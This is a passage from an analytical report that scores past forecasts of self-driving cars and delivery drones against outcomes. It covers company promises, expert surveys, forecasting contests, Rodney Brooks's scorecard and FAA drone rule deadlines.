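Companies were also more optimistic than the published literature. Their median prediction was 4 years ahead, compared with 6 years for the publications. The median company prediction was 4.5 years ahead for cars on sale to the public, 3.5 years for taxi and delivery services, and 1.5 years for the technology to be ready. Four of the six predictions about the technology came from Tesla.

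Much of this gap exists because the two groups were predicting different things. The publications gave 27 dates for when automated cars would be available to customers, and eight of these were for Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere. Those eight dates averaged almost 15 years ahead. The other 19 averaged 5.0 years, the same as the company predictions, and their median was 5 years against the companies' 4. The publications were also not entirely disinterested, since some came from consultancies that advise carmakers, such as BCG and Kearney.

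The review's verdict of "none" is also harsh because the review sets no threshold for mass deployment. A listed publication from 2014 predicted that Level 4 ride-hailing would be available in 2020, and Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix that October. A 2020 study from the research organization RAND predicted the same service for 2024, when Waymo was selling driverless rides in several cities.

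The review is also limited because it covers only American and worldwide forecasts, its sample of company statements was not systematic, and it ends just after California let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides in parts of San Francisco. Robotaxi use has since grown to hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

Some later target dates have now passed, with mixed results. Nissan promised to sell a driverless car by 2025 and Honda promised a production-ready Level 4 car, and neither has reached buyers. But in 2016 the parts maker Continental expected automated cars on motorways by 2025, and Mercedes began selling a Level 3 system for motorway traffic in 2022.

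Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, also made an accurate forecast the second time. In 2014 he predicted that his son would not need a driving licence in 2019. In 2019, when he was head of Aurora, he expected hundreds of self-driving cars on the road in five years, according to a Forbes headline. Waymo alone had about 700 in late 2024. Agrawal and colleagues report his figure as potentially thousands, which would have been too high.

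### Promises about cars

The table lists some of the best-known promises. Most come from Agrawal and colleagues, Lyft's and Baidu's from a 2021 Gizmodo Australia article, and Waymo's from Gibbs (2019), *Sensing the path ahead for autonomous cars*. As before, slip is measured from the end of the year named.

| Company and year | Promise | Date named | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars for the public | Before 2017 | Paid rides with safety drivers in December 2018, without them in October 2020 | 1.9 or 3.8 years |
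| Google, 2014 | Self-driving cars everywhere | 2019 | Not yet | 6.9 years so far |
| Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale in China | 2020 | Not yet | 5.9 years so far |
| BMW, 2016 | Cars at Level 3 or higher in production | 2021 | Level 3 in 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not yet | 4.9 years so far |
| Ford, 2017 | Level 4 ride-hailing vehicles in production | 2021 | Ford cancelled the project in 2022 | Abandoned |
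| General Motors (Cruise), 2017 | Robotaxis "at scale" in cities | 2019 | Small paid service from 2022, funding ended in 2024 | Abandoned |
| Honda, 2017 | Level 3 cars | 2020 | 100 cars from March 2021 | 0.2 years |
| Mercedes-Benz, 2018 | Level 3 cars | 2020 | On sale in May 2022 | 1.4 years |
| Tesla, 2019 | Driverless taxi service run by Tesla owners | 2020 | Tesla's own robotaxis ran without a monitor in 2026 | More than 5 years |
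| Waymo, 2019 | Cars without a safety driver in Phoenix | "Soon" | Open to everyone in October 2020 | About 1 year |

Honda came closest to launching when it had promised. Gizmodo Australia praised the company for being only three months late, while Agrawal and colleagues counted the promise as unmet. Both judgments are defensible, because Honda did lease cars, but only 100 of them after promising mass production.

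Ford scaled back its robotaxi plans before it missed its launch date. It had originally described a vehicle without a steering wheel. By late 2019 its partner Argo AI was saying the vehicle would work only in a specific part of a city, have a limited top speed, and not be for sale. Earlier that year Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, had admitted, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Ford abandoned the project in October 2022 and took a $2.7 billion charge.

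Lyft fell furthest short of its promise. Its president, John Zimmer, wrote in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Even if Lyft had provided all of Waymo's rides in 2026, they would have made up less than 3 percent of Lyft's total.

### Amazon's date for drone delivery

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, announced the company's drone delivery project on the American television programme *60 Minutes* on 1 December 2013. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, he said the system should be running within four or five years at most, but Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, recalls an estimate of at least four or five years.

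The Next Web's *Amazon plans to deliver packages via drones within the next 4-5 years* (2013) gave the same period for the expected start of operations. The Washington Times (2013) made the strongest claim, reporting that drones would make many of Amazon's deliveries within five years.

In the interview, Bezos called himself an optimist and ruled out a start before 2015, the earliest date he thought the FAA could have rules ready. He said he thought it could take four or five years. The fairest reading of this hedged guess is that he expected some service to start by the end of 2018. Amazon made a first trial delivery to a customer near Cambridge, England, in December 2016, but regular deliveries to American customers began only in December 2022, four years late.

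Bishop's headline describes the service as a 13-year-old promise that Amazon is only now set to keep. That makes sense if Amazon promised a nationwide service, in which case it is nearly eight years late.

### Wing, Zipline and the delivery record

Wing, the drone delivery project at Google's parent company Alphabet, set a firmer date. In November 2015 its head, David Vos, told an air traffic control conference, "Our goal is to have commercial business up and running in 2017." *Google Targets Drone Package Delivery in 2017*, in Transport Topics, reported this goal as something the company "expects". Wing opened a commercial service in Canberra, Australia, in April 2019, less than two years late, and another in Virginia that October.

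Zipline, an American company that started by carrying blood and medical supplies in Rwanda in 2016, has a better record on its recent targets, by its own account. The Robot Report's *Zipline raises over $600M in funding, surpasses 2M commercial drone deliveries* (2026) reports the company's statement that it beat its daily delivery target for one quarter by about 30 percent and reached the next quarter's target six weeks early. But Zipline announced these successes after the fact, and companies have little reason to publicise the internal targets they miss.

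Deliveries are now growing quickly. Zipline says it had made two million in total by January 2026 (Zipline, 2026), and the total had reached 2.5 million by July (Popa, 2026, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). In early November, Dina (2026) reported in *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* that the company had made more than a million deliveries this year in the Dallas-Fort Worth area alone, or over 3,000 a day.

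In June, Wing put its own delivery total at "well over one million" (sUAS News, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*, 2026), more than double its total a year earlier. Walmart reported more than 2 million drone deliveries by November (Ohlemeier, *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*, 2026). Wing and Zipline make deliveries for Walmart, so the three totals overlap.

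Amazon publishes vaguer figures. *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026) reported that Amazon's drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages so far in 2026 and were making thousands of deliveries a day from 11 American sites. *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026) reported that Amazon's one site in England, in Darlington, is limited to 100 deliveries a day.

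The companies have meanwhile set new targets.

| Companies | Target | Due | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nearly 500 US cities and towns | End of 2026 | About 80 in August 2026 |
| Wing and Walmart | More than 270 sites, reaching 40 million people | 2027 | 3 million customers in October 2026 |
| Uber and Zipline | 1 million deliveries a day | 2029 | First Uber Eats flights due in late 2026 |

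*Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives the figure for Wing's current reach. *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership* (Chen, 2026) reports that Uber set its target in August. If Zipline already makes 10,000 deliveries a day, which is a generous guess, it would have to more than quadruple its volume every year to reach a million a day by the end of 2029.

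Zipline has also asked the FAA to allow up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, according to *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026). That number is the maximum the approval would allow, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast.

### Testing hype as the cause

The simplest explanation for the missed dates is that companies exaggerated to attract investors, customers or staff. If so, people with a stake should have been more optimistic than people without one. The median forecast fits this, at 4 years for people with a stake and 6 years for the others, but the gap mostly disappears when the Level 5 forecasts are left out.

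Many people with no product to sell also made forecasts that were far off. In 2016 the news site Business Insider predicted that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, according to Gizmodo Australia. That figure included cars that were not fully autonomous, but the site also expected cars that needed no driver to arrive in 2019.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies gave earlier dates than researchers and public bodies. One is financial interest, and the other is that outsiders lacked current data on the technology and relied on how earlier inventions had spread. If better information had been the main difference, the companies' dates should have been more accurate, but they were at least as far off as the others.

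Hype could still explain the outsiders' mistakes if they copied the companies' dates, and most articles in the review did take their dates from elsewhere. Carmakers may have got their optimism from technology firms. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote in 2019 that hearing "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs had worn car executives down. Gibbs describes the carmakers' reaction as a fear of missing out, which consultants helped to spread.

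On this account, the executives believed their own dates. Ford's loss fits that explanation better than deliberate exaggeration, since a company that knew its date was false would have had little reason to spend billions trying to meet it. Ford could still have announced a somewhat earlier date than its engineers advised.

Some announcements coincided with fundraising. Tesla promised robotaxis for 2020 at an investor event on 22 April 2019, and ten days later it began raising more than $2 billion. In January 2026, Zipline announced its two-millionth delivery, a funding round of more than $600 million and its expansion to Houston and Phoenix in a single statement. In November it announced another $1.5 billion in funding on the same day as its agreement with Walmart for 300 new sites. Uber invested in that round, three months after setting its target of a million deliveries a day with Zipline.

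Transport Topics' *Drone Delivery Startup Zipline Eclipses $7.6B Valuation* quotes Antonio Gracias, founder of the investment firm Valor, who expects delivery by autonomous aircraft to become standard in five to ten years. Valor had just invested in Zipline.

But a company that is raising money also has good reason to publish real achievements, and Zipline's January statement was largely about deliveries it had already made. The need to raise money can't explain the dates Google and Amazon gave, because they paid for their projects themselves. Amazon had a different commercial motive, since the Bezos interview was broadcast on the evening before Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. A proper test would compare the dates a company gave near its funding rounds with those it gave at other times, but there are too few cases here to do that.

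Tesla kept making the same mistake, which is the best evidence of hype. Its predictions in the review were made from 2016 to 2021, and none was for more than about two years ahead. Each miss should have led the company to allow more time. Urmson did lower his forecast, from self-driving cars everywhere to hundreds of them. Later market forecasts suggest that the industry as a whole adjusted too. The World Economic Forum (2025) now describes earlier predictions as "overly optimistic" and expects large-scale use to take longer than most people had assumed.

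### Demonstrations and rare events

The rival explanation is that engineers had working prototypes and misjudged how much harder it would be to handle rare events. Nick Rogers, head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, told Gibbs in 2019 that the industry could get 80 percent of the way "very, very quickly", but that no accidents would be acceptable once the car was driving itself.

A successful demonstration says very little about rare events. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. The chance that it completes a 20-mile demonstration without one is

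e^(−20/1,000) = 0.98

or 98 percent. Almost everyone who watches a single demonstration will see a car that appears to work. American drivers, by comparison, have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles.

Proving that a car is safe enough takes far more driving. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. A company that wants 95 percent confidence that its cars have no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles must drive about 300 million miles without one. A hundred test cars that each covered 100,000 miles a year would need 30 years. Waymo, at its pace in the spring of 2026, would need about a year and a half. Companies can learn faster from less serious crashes, which are more frequent, but then they must assume that fatal crashes become rarer as minor ones do.

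Progress also tends to slow as a system improves, because engineers fix the common faults first. Reliability growth models describe this pattern, often with a failure rate that falls as a power of total test mileage. If the power is −0.5, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes a hundred times as many total miles. A team that cut its failure rate tenfold by going from 1,000 to 100,000 test miles would need to reach 10 million miles for the next tenfold cut. If the team expected to repeat its first year's progress every year, it would set its launch date much too early.

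*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2025) combines this kind of model with limits on computing power to estimate when driverless cars will arrive.

The delays between first demonstrations and regular service are consistent with this account. Google gave its first ride in a car with no driver in Austin in 2015, five years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Amazon made its first trial drone delivery six years before it began regular service in the United States.

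Rare events also seriously harmed companies that were already operating. In October 2023 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service the next year. Construction zones, another rare case, led to Waymo's freeway suspensions in 2026.

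The car promises in the table follow the same pattern. Honda and Mercedes were less than two years late with the Level 3 cars they promised. The longest delays were for cars with no driver to take over. But cautious companies may both promise less and plan better, so the pattern does not prove that rare events caused the delays.

Engineers knew about the problem, however. Bezos said in the 2013 interview that the hard part was "all the redundancy, all the reliability" needed to keep a drone from landing on someone's head. He also expected that proving the drones safe to the FAA would take years (Stern, 2013, *Amazon Prime Air*). In 2017 McKinsey warned that validating Level 4 cars might take years because the cars had to encounter many uncommon situations (quoted in Gizmodo Australia). Companies misjudged how long the work would take, which they had no good way to measure.

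Ziv Binyamini, whose company Foretellix sells testing tools to carmakers, told Gibbs in 2019 that developers "don't know when they're done". He had a commercial interest in saying this, but the mileage calculations support the claim.

Drone companies could avoid some rare events by changing their designs. Amazon's 2013 prototype landed on the customer's doorstep, where people and pets might be. Zipline's first drones drop parcels by parachute. Its newer model stays about 330 feet up and lowers the parcel in a pod on a tether. Wing's drones also use a tether.

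Zipline reports flying 150 million miles without a major safety incident. If its count of incidents is complete, the same calculation used for cars gives 95 percent confidence that its rate is below one such incident per 50 million miles. Robotaxis can't keep their distance from people the way Zipline's drones can.

Cost may matter as much as reliability. When McKinsey later asked people in the industry about the obstacles to fully autonomous driving, they named high costs as the biggest, ahead of technology and liability. McKinsey's *Where to next?* interprets this as a sign that the industry is moving from development to deployment. It also reports that cost estimates rose as launch dates kept slipping, so some of the cost may come from dealing with rare events.

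### Dates meant to motivate

Companies can also defend an early date as a target. A manager who expects a project to take five years may announce that it will take three, because staff work harder under a tight deadline. This is a reasonable way to run an engineering team. On this view, a company that finishes in four years has done well, and outsiders were wrong to treat the date as a forecast.

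The defence that ambitious deadlines motivate people works best for dates missed by a modest proportion. Honda took about 1.1 times as long as it had said, Wing 1.6 times and Amazon 1.8 times. In 2019 Tesla promised robotaxis within about 20 months, but it took roughly four times as long to carry passengers without a monitor. Such an unrealistic deadline is unlikely to motivate anyone for long.

A company's forecasts can influence its customers as well as its engineers. In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that buying any other car would be "financially insane" because a Tesla would be able to drive itself. People who bought a Tesla on that advice paid for a capability that the company had only forecast.

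Vos gave his 2017 date for Wing to people in air traffic control and said the project was "pretty much on a campaign" with the FAA and the drone industry, DroneLife reported. Two weeks later he told another conference that the company was "anxious to get things done yesterday". CIO's *Google Wing head 'anxious to get things done yesterday'* (2015) described this as pressure on regulators, who still heavily restricted commercial flights. Such a date can be useful to a company even if the company misses it, because it can blame the regulator for the delay.

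## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and public scorecards

If companies predicted early dates mainly because they had something to sell, people with less at stake should have forecast better, and people who publish their own errors better still. Surveys of specialists, contests among volunteer forecasters, and one roboticist's yearly scoring of his own predictions allow a rough check of this.

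### Underwood's panel and its outcomes

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions several times, anonymously, and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* describes a three-round study with 20 specialists in robotics, cars and transport, run from the University of Michigan–Dearborn. He asked them when each of six automated systems would reach the American market. In July 2014 he put the same questions to attendees of a symposium on automated vehicles in San Francisco, and 217 of about 560 replied. In October he surveyed 157 people, most of them engineers, at an SAE conference in Detroit.

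| System | Panel median (middle half of answers) | Symposium median | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle in pedestrian areas | 2016 (2015–2017) | 2018 | Trials from 2017, with an attendant aboard |
| Freeway driving, human takes over on request | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2019 | Mercedes from about the start of 2024, in slow traffic |
| Freeway driving, car can stop safely by itself | 2019 (2018–2022) | 2020 | Waymo's taxis from November 2025 |
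| Truck platoons | 2020 (2019–2022) | 2020 | Not on the market |
| City and freeway driving, human may ignore the road | 2025 (2024–2028) | 2025 | Robotaxis only |
| Driving anywhere with nobody aboard | 2030 (2025–2035) | 2030 | Not yet |

The shuttle date was roughly right, because Underwood's definition allowed an attendant. The freeway dates were at least five years too early. The Level 3 question also described a car that drives from entrance to exit in normal traffic, which Mercedes did not offer. The specialists did worse on Level 3 than Honda and Mercedes, which promised such cars for 2020 and were less than two years late. But the carmakers made their promises three or four years after the survey, which gave them an advantage. Most of Underwood's specialists worked in or near the car industry, so they had a stake in the subject.

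The panel misjudged robotaxis in the opposite direction. Underwood's last category was a car that could drive on any road without a human, with a robot taxi as the example, so respondents had no way to forecast a driverless taxi limited to certain areas. Waymo opened such a service in 2020, ten years before the panel's median date for the category. Robotaxis are still spreading as services confined to mapped areas, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026).

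The fifth date, for a car that drives itself in cities and on freeways, passed at the end of 2025 with no such car on sale. That may be changing. Tesla has opened Cybercab sales to "select" customers, according to a Wall Street Journal headline cited in *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a paper on sharing private self-driving cars.

### Agreement among experts

Underwood took a narrow spread of answers as a sign of consensus. The middle half of the panel's answers spanned only three years for platoons, in which trucks follow each other closely under automatic control to save fuel. The median answer at the symposium was the same. But Daimler, a leading developer, gave up on platoons in 2019 because they saved too little fuel, so the panel's agreement was weak evidence of whether platoons would arrive.

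Some of the agreement probably came from the method. Across all the systems, "never" answers fell from nine in the first round to one in the third. Underwood read this as growing confidence in the technology, but panelists could equally have moved towards the group's answers once they saw them. Anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to a famous colleague, but the group's median can still influence them. The people surveyed in San Francisco and Detroit also saw the panel's results before they answered, so their similar dates don't independently support the panel's.

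Underwood told the Detroit audience that 2020 was "the date for introduction of all these systems", as WardsAuto (2014) reported. This was a much bolder forecast than the medians in his own survey, which were 2025 for city driving and 2030 for full automation.

The three groups also disagreed about the main obstacles to a car that can drive anywhere. The panel ranked technology as the hardest of seven barriers. The symposium ranked it fourth, behind legal liability, regulation and cost, and the Detroit group ranked it last. The symposium's doubts about Level 3 were better founded. Farooq and colleagues report that 55 percent of its respondents thought Level 3 impractical because drivers might not take over in time. Yet the symposium's median forecast for the arrival of Level 3 on freeways was 2019.

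### Other surveys

Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away* reports a more cautious forecast from an informal poll of 300 car, energy and technology executives. Nearly 75 percent did not expect American consumers to be able to buy a Level 5 car before 2030, and they have been right so far. Executives with a commercial stake could evidently be cautious when asked about a car that drives everywhere, while their industry was promising narrower products within a few years.

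The general public was far too optimistic about self-driving cars. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* combines 15 online surveys from 2014 to 2019, with 18,970 respondents in 128 countries. The median answer for the respondent's own country was 2030. Even if every new car drove itself from tomorrow, a country that replaces one car in fifteen each year would need seven and a half years to replace half its fleet. The public's date can therefore no longer be met, unless software updates could make ordinary cars driverless.

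A second Delphi panel, which the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers ran in early 2018, looked as far ahead as 2050, so its longest-range forecast can't be scored for decades. The firm's *What do Leading Transportation Experts Say About AV Travel in 2050?* says that the panel expected wider adoption than other studies, which on average put self-driving cars at about 60 percent of the fleet by 2050.

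Repeated surveys can show whether a forecast date is getting closer. McKinsey found in its latest survey of industry experts that expected dates had slipped by one to two years on average since its 2023 survey. The experts now expect robotaxis to reach large scale worldwide in 2030. When a forecast date slips by about a year each year, respondents are still predicting about the same wait.

### The Wharton and Good Judgment contest

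Forecasting contests avoid two weaknesses of surveys by giving each question a closing date and each participant a score. From July 2017 to August 2018, the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and the forecasting company Good Judgment ran one on new vehicle technology. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight about self-driving vehicles and nine about electric ones. Participants could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

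Good Judgment scores forecasts with the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including those that did not happen. If a forecaster gives an event a 15 percent chance and it happens, the score is

(0.15 − 1)² + (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 + 0.7225 = 1.445

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. The site averages each day's score while the question is open, so someone who is right early does better than someone who switches to the right answer in the last week.

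The ten leading forecasters had average scores between 0.131 and 0.357, while the median participant scored between 0.336 and 0.426 on the same sets of questions. Three of the ten had also been in the top ten of the first contest, in 2016. With more than 1,500 people in each contest, the expected overlap by chance would be far below one person. Some of the overlap reflects effort, because answering many questions helps a person's rank, but it is still reasonable evidence that some people forecast this industry better than others.

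The crowd as a whole ended up favoring the wrong outcome on only two questions, one about Tesla and one about Waymo. On the Tesla question, it predicted 36,000 to 43,000 Model 3 deliveries over a year, but the company delivered 28,394. Participants had relied on a tracker that estimated production rather than deliveries.

The crowd was much less accurate at the start. The initial consensus was optimistic on six of the eight self-driving questions, and it proved wrong on three of those. Forecasters initially gave General Motors about a 70 percent chance of testing an automated car in New York City by April 2018, which it did not do. They gave a similar probability that one to three companies would hold permits for driverless testing in California by July 2018, but none did. In early June, they still gave that outcome only about a 15 percent chance. They also gave a probability of up to 90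 percent that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving automated cars in the first half of 2018, but it received 26.

Eight of the 17 questions asked whether a company or government would do something new. Always answering that nothing would happen would have been right on six of them, while the crowd's opening favourite was right on four. The crowd's favourite was right on seven by the time the questions closed, but much of the news was already out by then.

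### The Waymo question

The crowd's worst miss was on whether Waymo would "launch a driverless transportation service open to the public" before July 2018, though whether it was a miss depends on how one reads the question. Forecasters started at about 75 percent in mid-November 2017, fell to about 50 percent in December and had settled at 15 percent when the organisers resolved the question as "yes" on 13 March 2018. The crowd's average score over those four months was about 1.0, twice as bad as that of a constant 50 percent forecast.

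By early 2018 almost every forecaster was more than 80 percent sure of either "yes" or "no", a split that the average concealed. The "no" group was larger, and its members cited legal liability, uncertainty about the technology and public mistrust.

The organisers counted Waymo's Early Rider programme, in which the company chose members of the public to try its cars. The published rules allowed this, even with a Waymo employee in the car, as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat, so the resolution was fair.

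This result is misleading as evidence about adoption. Few people would call a service that chooses its passengers open to the public, and Waymo did not open driverless rides to everyone until October 2020. Under the ordinary meaning of "open to the public", the 15 percent forecast was good and would have scored 0.045. The participant numbers are also unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues' summary table lists 370 forecasters for this question, but their detailed account gives 520, the figure for a question about a Tesla factory.

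### Who forecast well

The contest grew out of the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites his 2005 finding that even seasoned experts often predict no better than chance. In *Peering into a crystal ball* (2023), a peer-reviewed paper that grew out of the vehicle contests, Kapoor and Wilde argue that good forecasters keep looking for relevant news and revise their probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, in proportion to how strongly the news favours one outcome over another. Their tests supported this regardless of a person's experience or expertise.

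Kapoor and Wilde also found that careful updating helps less when uncertainty is high. Their result therefore applies less well to forecasts made in 2014 or 2016 for 2025, because uncertainty was very high at the time and little news could settle the matter. Forecasters can use monthly production figures to update their estimates of this year's sales, but they had no comparable data for cars that nobody had yet built.

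### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He has scored them every January since and intends to continue until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that the predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

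| Prediction for the United States | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo near Phoenix, October 2020 |
| Such taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities by October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with any pick-up and drop-off point, in a limited area of a major city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 |
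| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 | No known plans |
| Electric cars are 30% of new car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks was right about the general pace, unlike most of the industry. He keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were supposed to come true by the end of 2025, and by his count none did. His own forecast of ten cities was accurate to within about a year and a half.

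His forecast for a robotaxi service that works like an ordinary taxi was much too late. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years before his earliest date. Instead of marking the prediction as wrong, he put it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing".

Brooks argues in his defence that the cars are not truly driverless, because remote staff help them when they get stuck. A power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is good evidence that this help matters. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo paused the service, though it said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

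But a car that receives remote advice still counts as self-driving under the standard definition, so Brooks's prediction failed. He has also applied his own standard unevenly. In a post from the summer of 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he let services with remote operators count towards the 50 cities. The looser rule could not have changed the result there, because Waymo was far short of 50.

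The form of his predictions also makes his record look better. "No earlier than 2023" is correct if the event happens in 2024 or never, so a forecaster could get a perfect record by choosing dates far enough in the future. Only one of his self-driving predictions, that a city will reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, also has a latest date, and he now expects to miss it.

Brooks's January 2026 comments on Tesla held up less well. He wrote that its robotaxi without driver controls was "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never arrive. By late November, riders had logged 518 of these cars in Texas. Scoring his predictions publicly kept Brooks honest about delays, but he still underestimated the technology once it began to work.

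### The share of rides in 2027 and 2030

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. One question is about self-driving cars' share of American ride-hailing trips, which is much easier to score than the arrival of "full automation".

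The experts' median forecast for self-driving vehicles' share of ride-hailing trips in 2027 is 7.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The superforecaster interviewed there predicts 2.2 percent. Waymo's share is now about 0.7 percent, so the experts' figure would need roughly a tenfold rise within about a year, and the superforecaster's a threefold one. Waymo's rides have lately grown by about 55 percent a year. Tesla and other operators will add some trips, but both forecasts look high, especially the experts'.

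For 2030 the superforecaster expects 17.3 percent, assuming the share doubles every year after 2027. He warns that a single flat year, perhaps after an accident and a regulatory backlash, would change the forecast dramatically. It would halve the 2030 share to about 8.7 percent, close to the 8 percent in Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous Vehicle Market Forecast to Grow Ridesharing Presence*. One flat year would therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two forecasts.

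### What one-year questions can show

Short-term questions are good for finding out who forecasts well, because they produce many results quickly. They are a poor guide to adoption over a decade, partly because errors in growth rates compound. A forecast that overestimates yearly logarithmic growth by 0.2 is 22 percent too high after one year, which may seem accurate enough, but after ten years it is more than seven times the actual figure. The FAA's drone forecasts, which missed by much more at five years than at one, show a mild version of this.

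When a question has a deadline, the Brier score is also the same whether the event happens slightly late or never. In the 2017–18 contest, the right answer to whether Tesla would announce a Chinese factory before July 2018 was "no", but Tesla announced one on 10 July. The right answer to how many driverless testing permits California would issue was zero, but Waymo received the first in October 2018. Audi's Level 3 system, which the crowd correctly expected to miss its July 2018 deadline, never reached customers. For someone planning ten years ahead, a forecast that the first two events would happen by their deadlines was nearly right.

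A forecaster who answered "no" to every question about new services would have scored well in most years since 2015, but would have missed Waymo's growth from a few hundred cars to more than 4,000 in two years.

Asking the same people about a near date and a later one is a better test. Good Judgment and Wharton have begun to do this in Good Judgment Open's *Vehicle Innovation Challenge*, which has eight pairs of questions, each pair asking about the end of 2025 and about 2027. Once the 2027 outcomes are known, the organisers can check whether the forecasters who did best on the first date also did best on the second, though the two-year gap is much shorter than the ten years that most adoption forecasts cover.

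## What regulation explains

Companies and trade bodies often blame late rules for missed forecasts. AUVSI did so in advance in 2013, when it named "the lack of a regulatory structure" as the main obstacle to commercial drones and wrote that without new rules its forecast would measure what the country had lost. If late rules were the main cause, a forecast should be roughly accurate once its start date is moved to the day the rules took effect, and places that allowed the technology early should have met the forecasts.

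Late rules can explain only forecasts that were too high. The FAA based its 2012 forecast of 10,000 commercial drones on "the expected regulatory environment", according to a news report by Schoffstall. The rules came later than expected, but the forecast was still far too low.

### American drone rules and their deadlines

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to finish a rule for small drones by August 2014 and to integrate drones safely into the airspace by September 2015. In 2014, auditors at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, warned that the agency would miss both dates. They blamed the FAA's lack of certification requirements and air traffic procedures, but also the technical problem that drones had little ability to detect and avoid other aircraft (Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems*).

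The FAA had granted more than 1,700 individual exemptions by the time the second deadline passed (Vegetable Growers News, *Deadline for integrating unmanned aerial systems into U.S. commercial airspace passes*, 2015). Part 107 took effect on 29 August 2016. It allowed flights below 400 feet, in daylight and within the pilot's sight, according to GPS World's summary. A 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people and at night.

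Drone flights beyond visual line of sight still need an exemption or a waiver, which is individual permission to depart from a rule. The FAA convened a committee in June 2021 to advise on a general rule. The committee, whose members included Amazon and Wing, made 70 recommendations, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Congress set new deadlines for the rule in 2024.

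| Due | Date set by | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule for small drones | Congress, 2012 | August 2014 | In force August 2016, 2 years late |
| Safe integration of drones | Congress, 2012 | September 2015 | Flights within sight 11 months late, longer flights still by waiver or exemption |
| Proposed rule for flights beyond sight | Congress, 2024 | September 2024 | August 2025, 11 months late |
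| Final rule for flights beyond sight | President Trump, 2025 | 1 February 2026 | 10 months late so far |
| Final rule for flights beyond sight | Congress, 2024 | 7 December 2026 | Still under review on 3 December |

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule, known as Part 108, since 10 July. The main dispute is over right of way. Drones must currently yield to all other aircraft, but the FAA proposes that, in some airspace, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should yield to drones. DroneXL (2026) blames this dispute, rather than bureaucratic delay, for the missed February deadline.

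The dispute exists partly because the technical problem of 2014 remains unsolved. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), most operators with a waiver detect other aircraft by receiving their position broadcasts. This does not work for gliders, crop dusters and other aircraft that may fly without broadcasting. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect them, but these add weight or have other limits. The FAA told GAO that a new technology is needed. The rule is late partly because the technology is not ready, so the effects of regulation and technology can't be fully separated.

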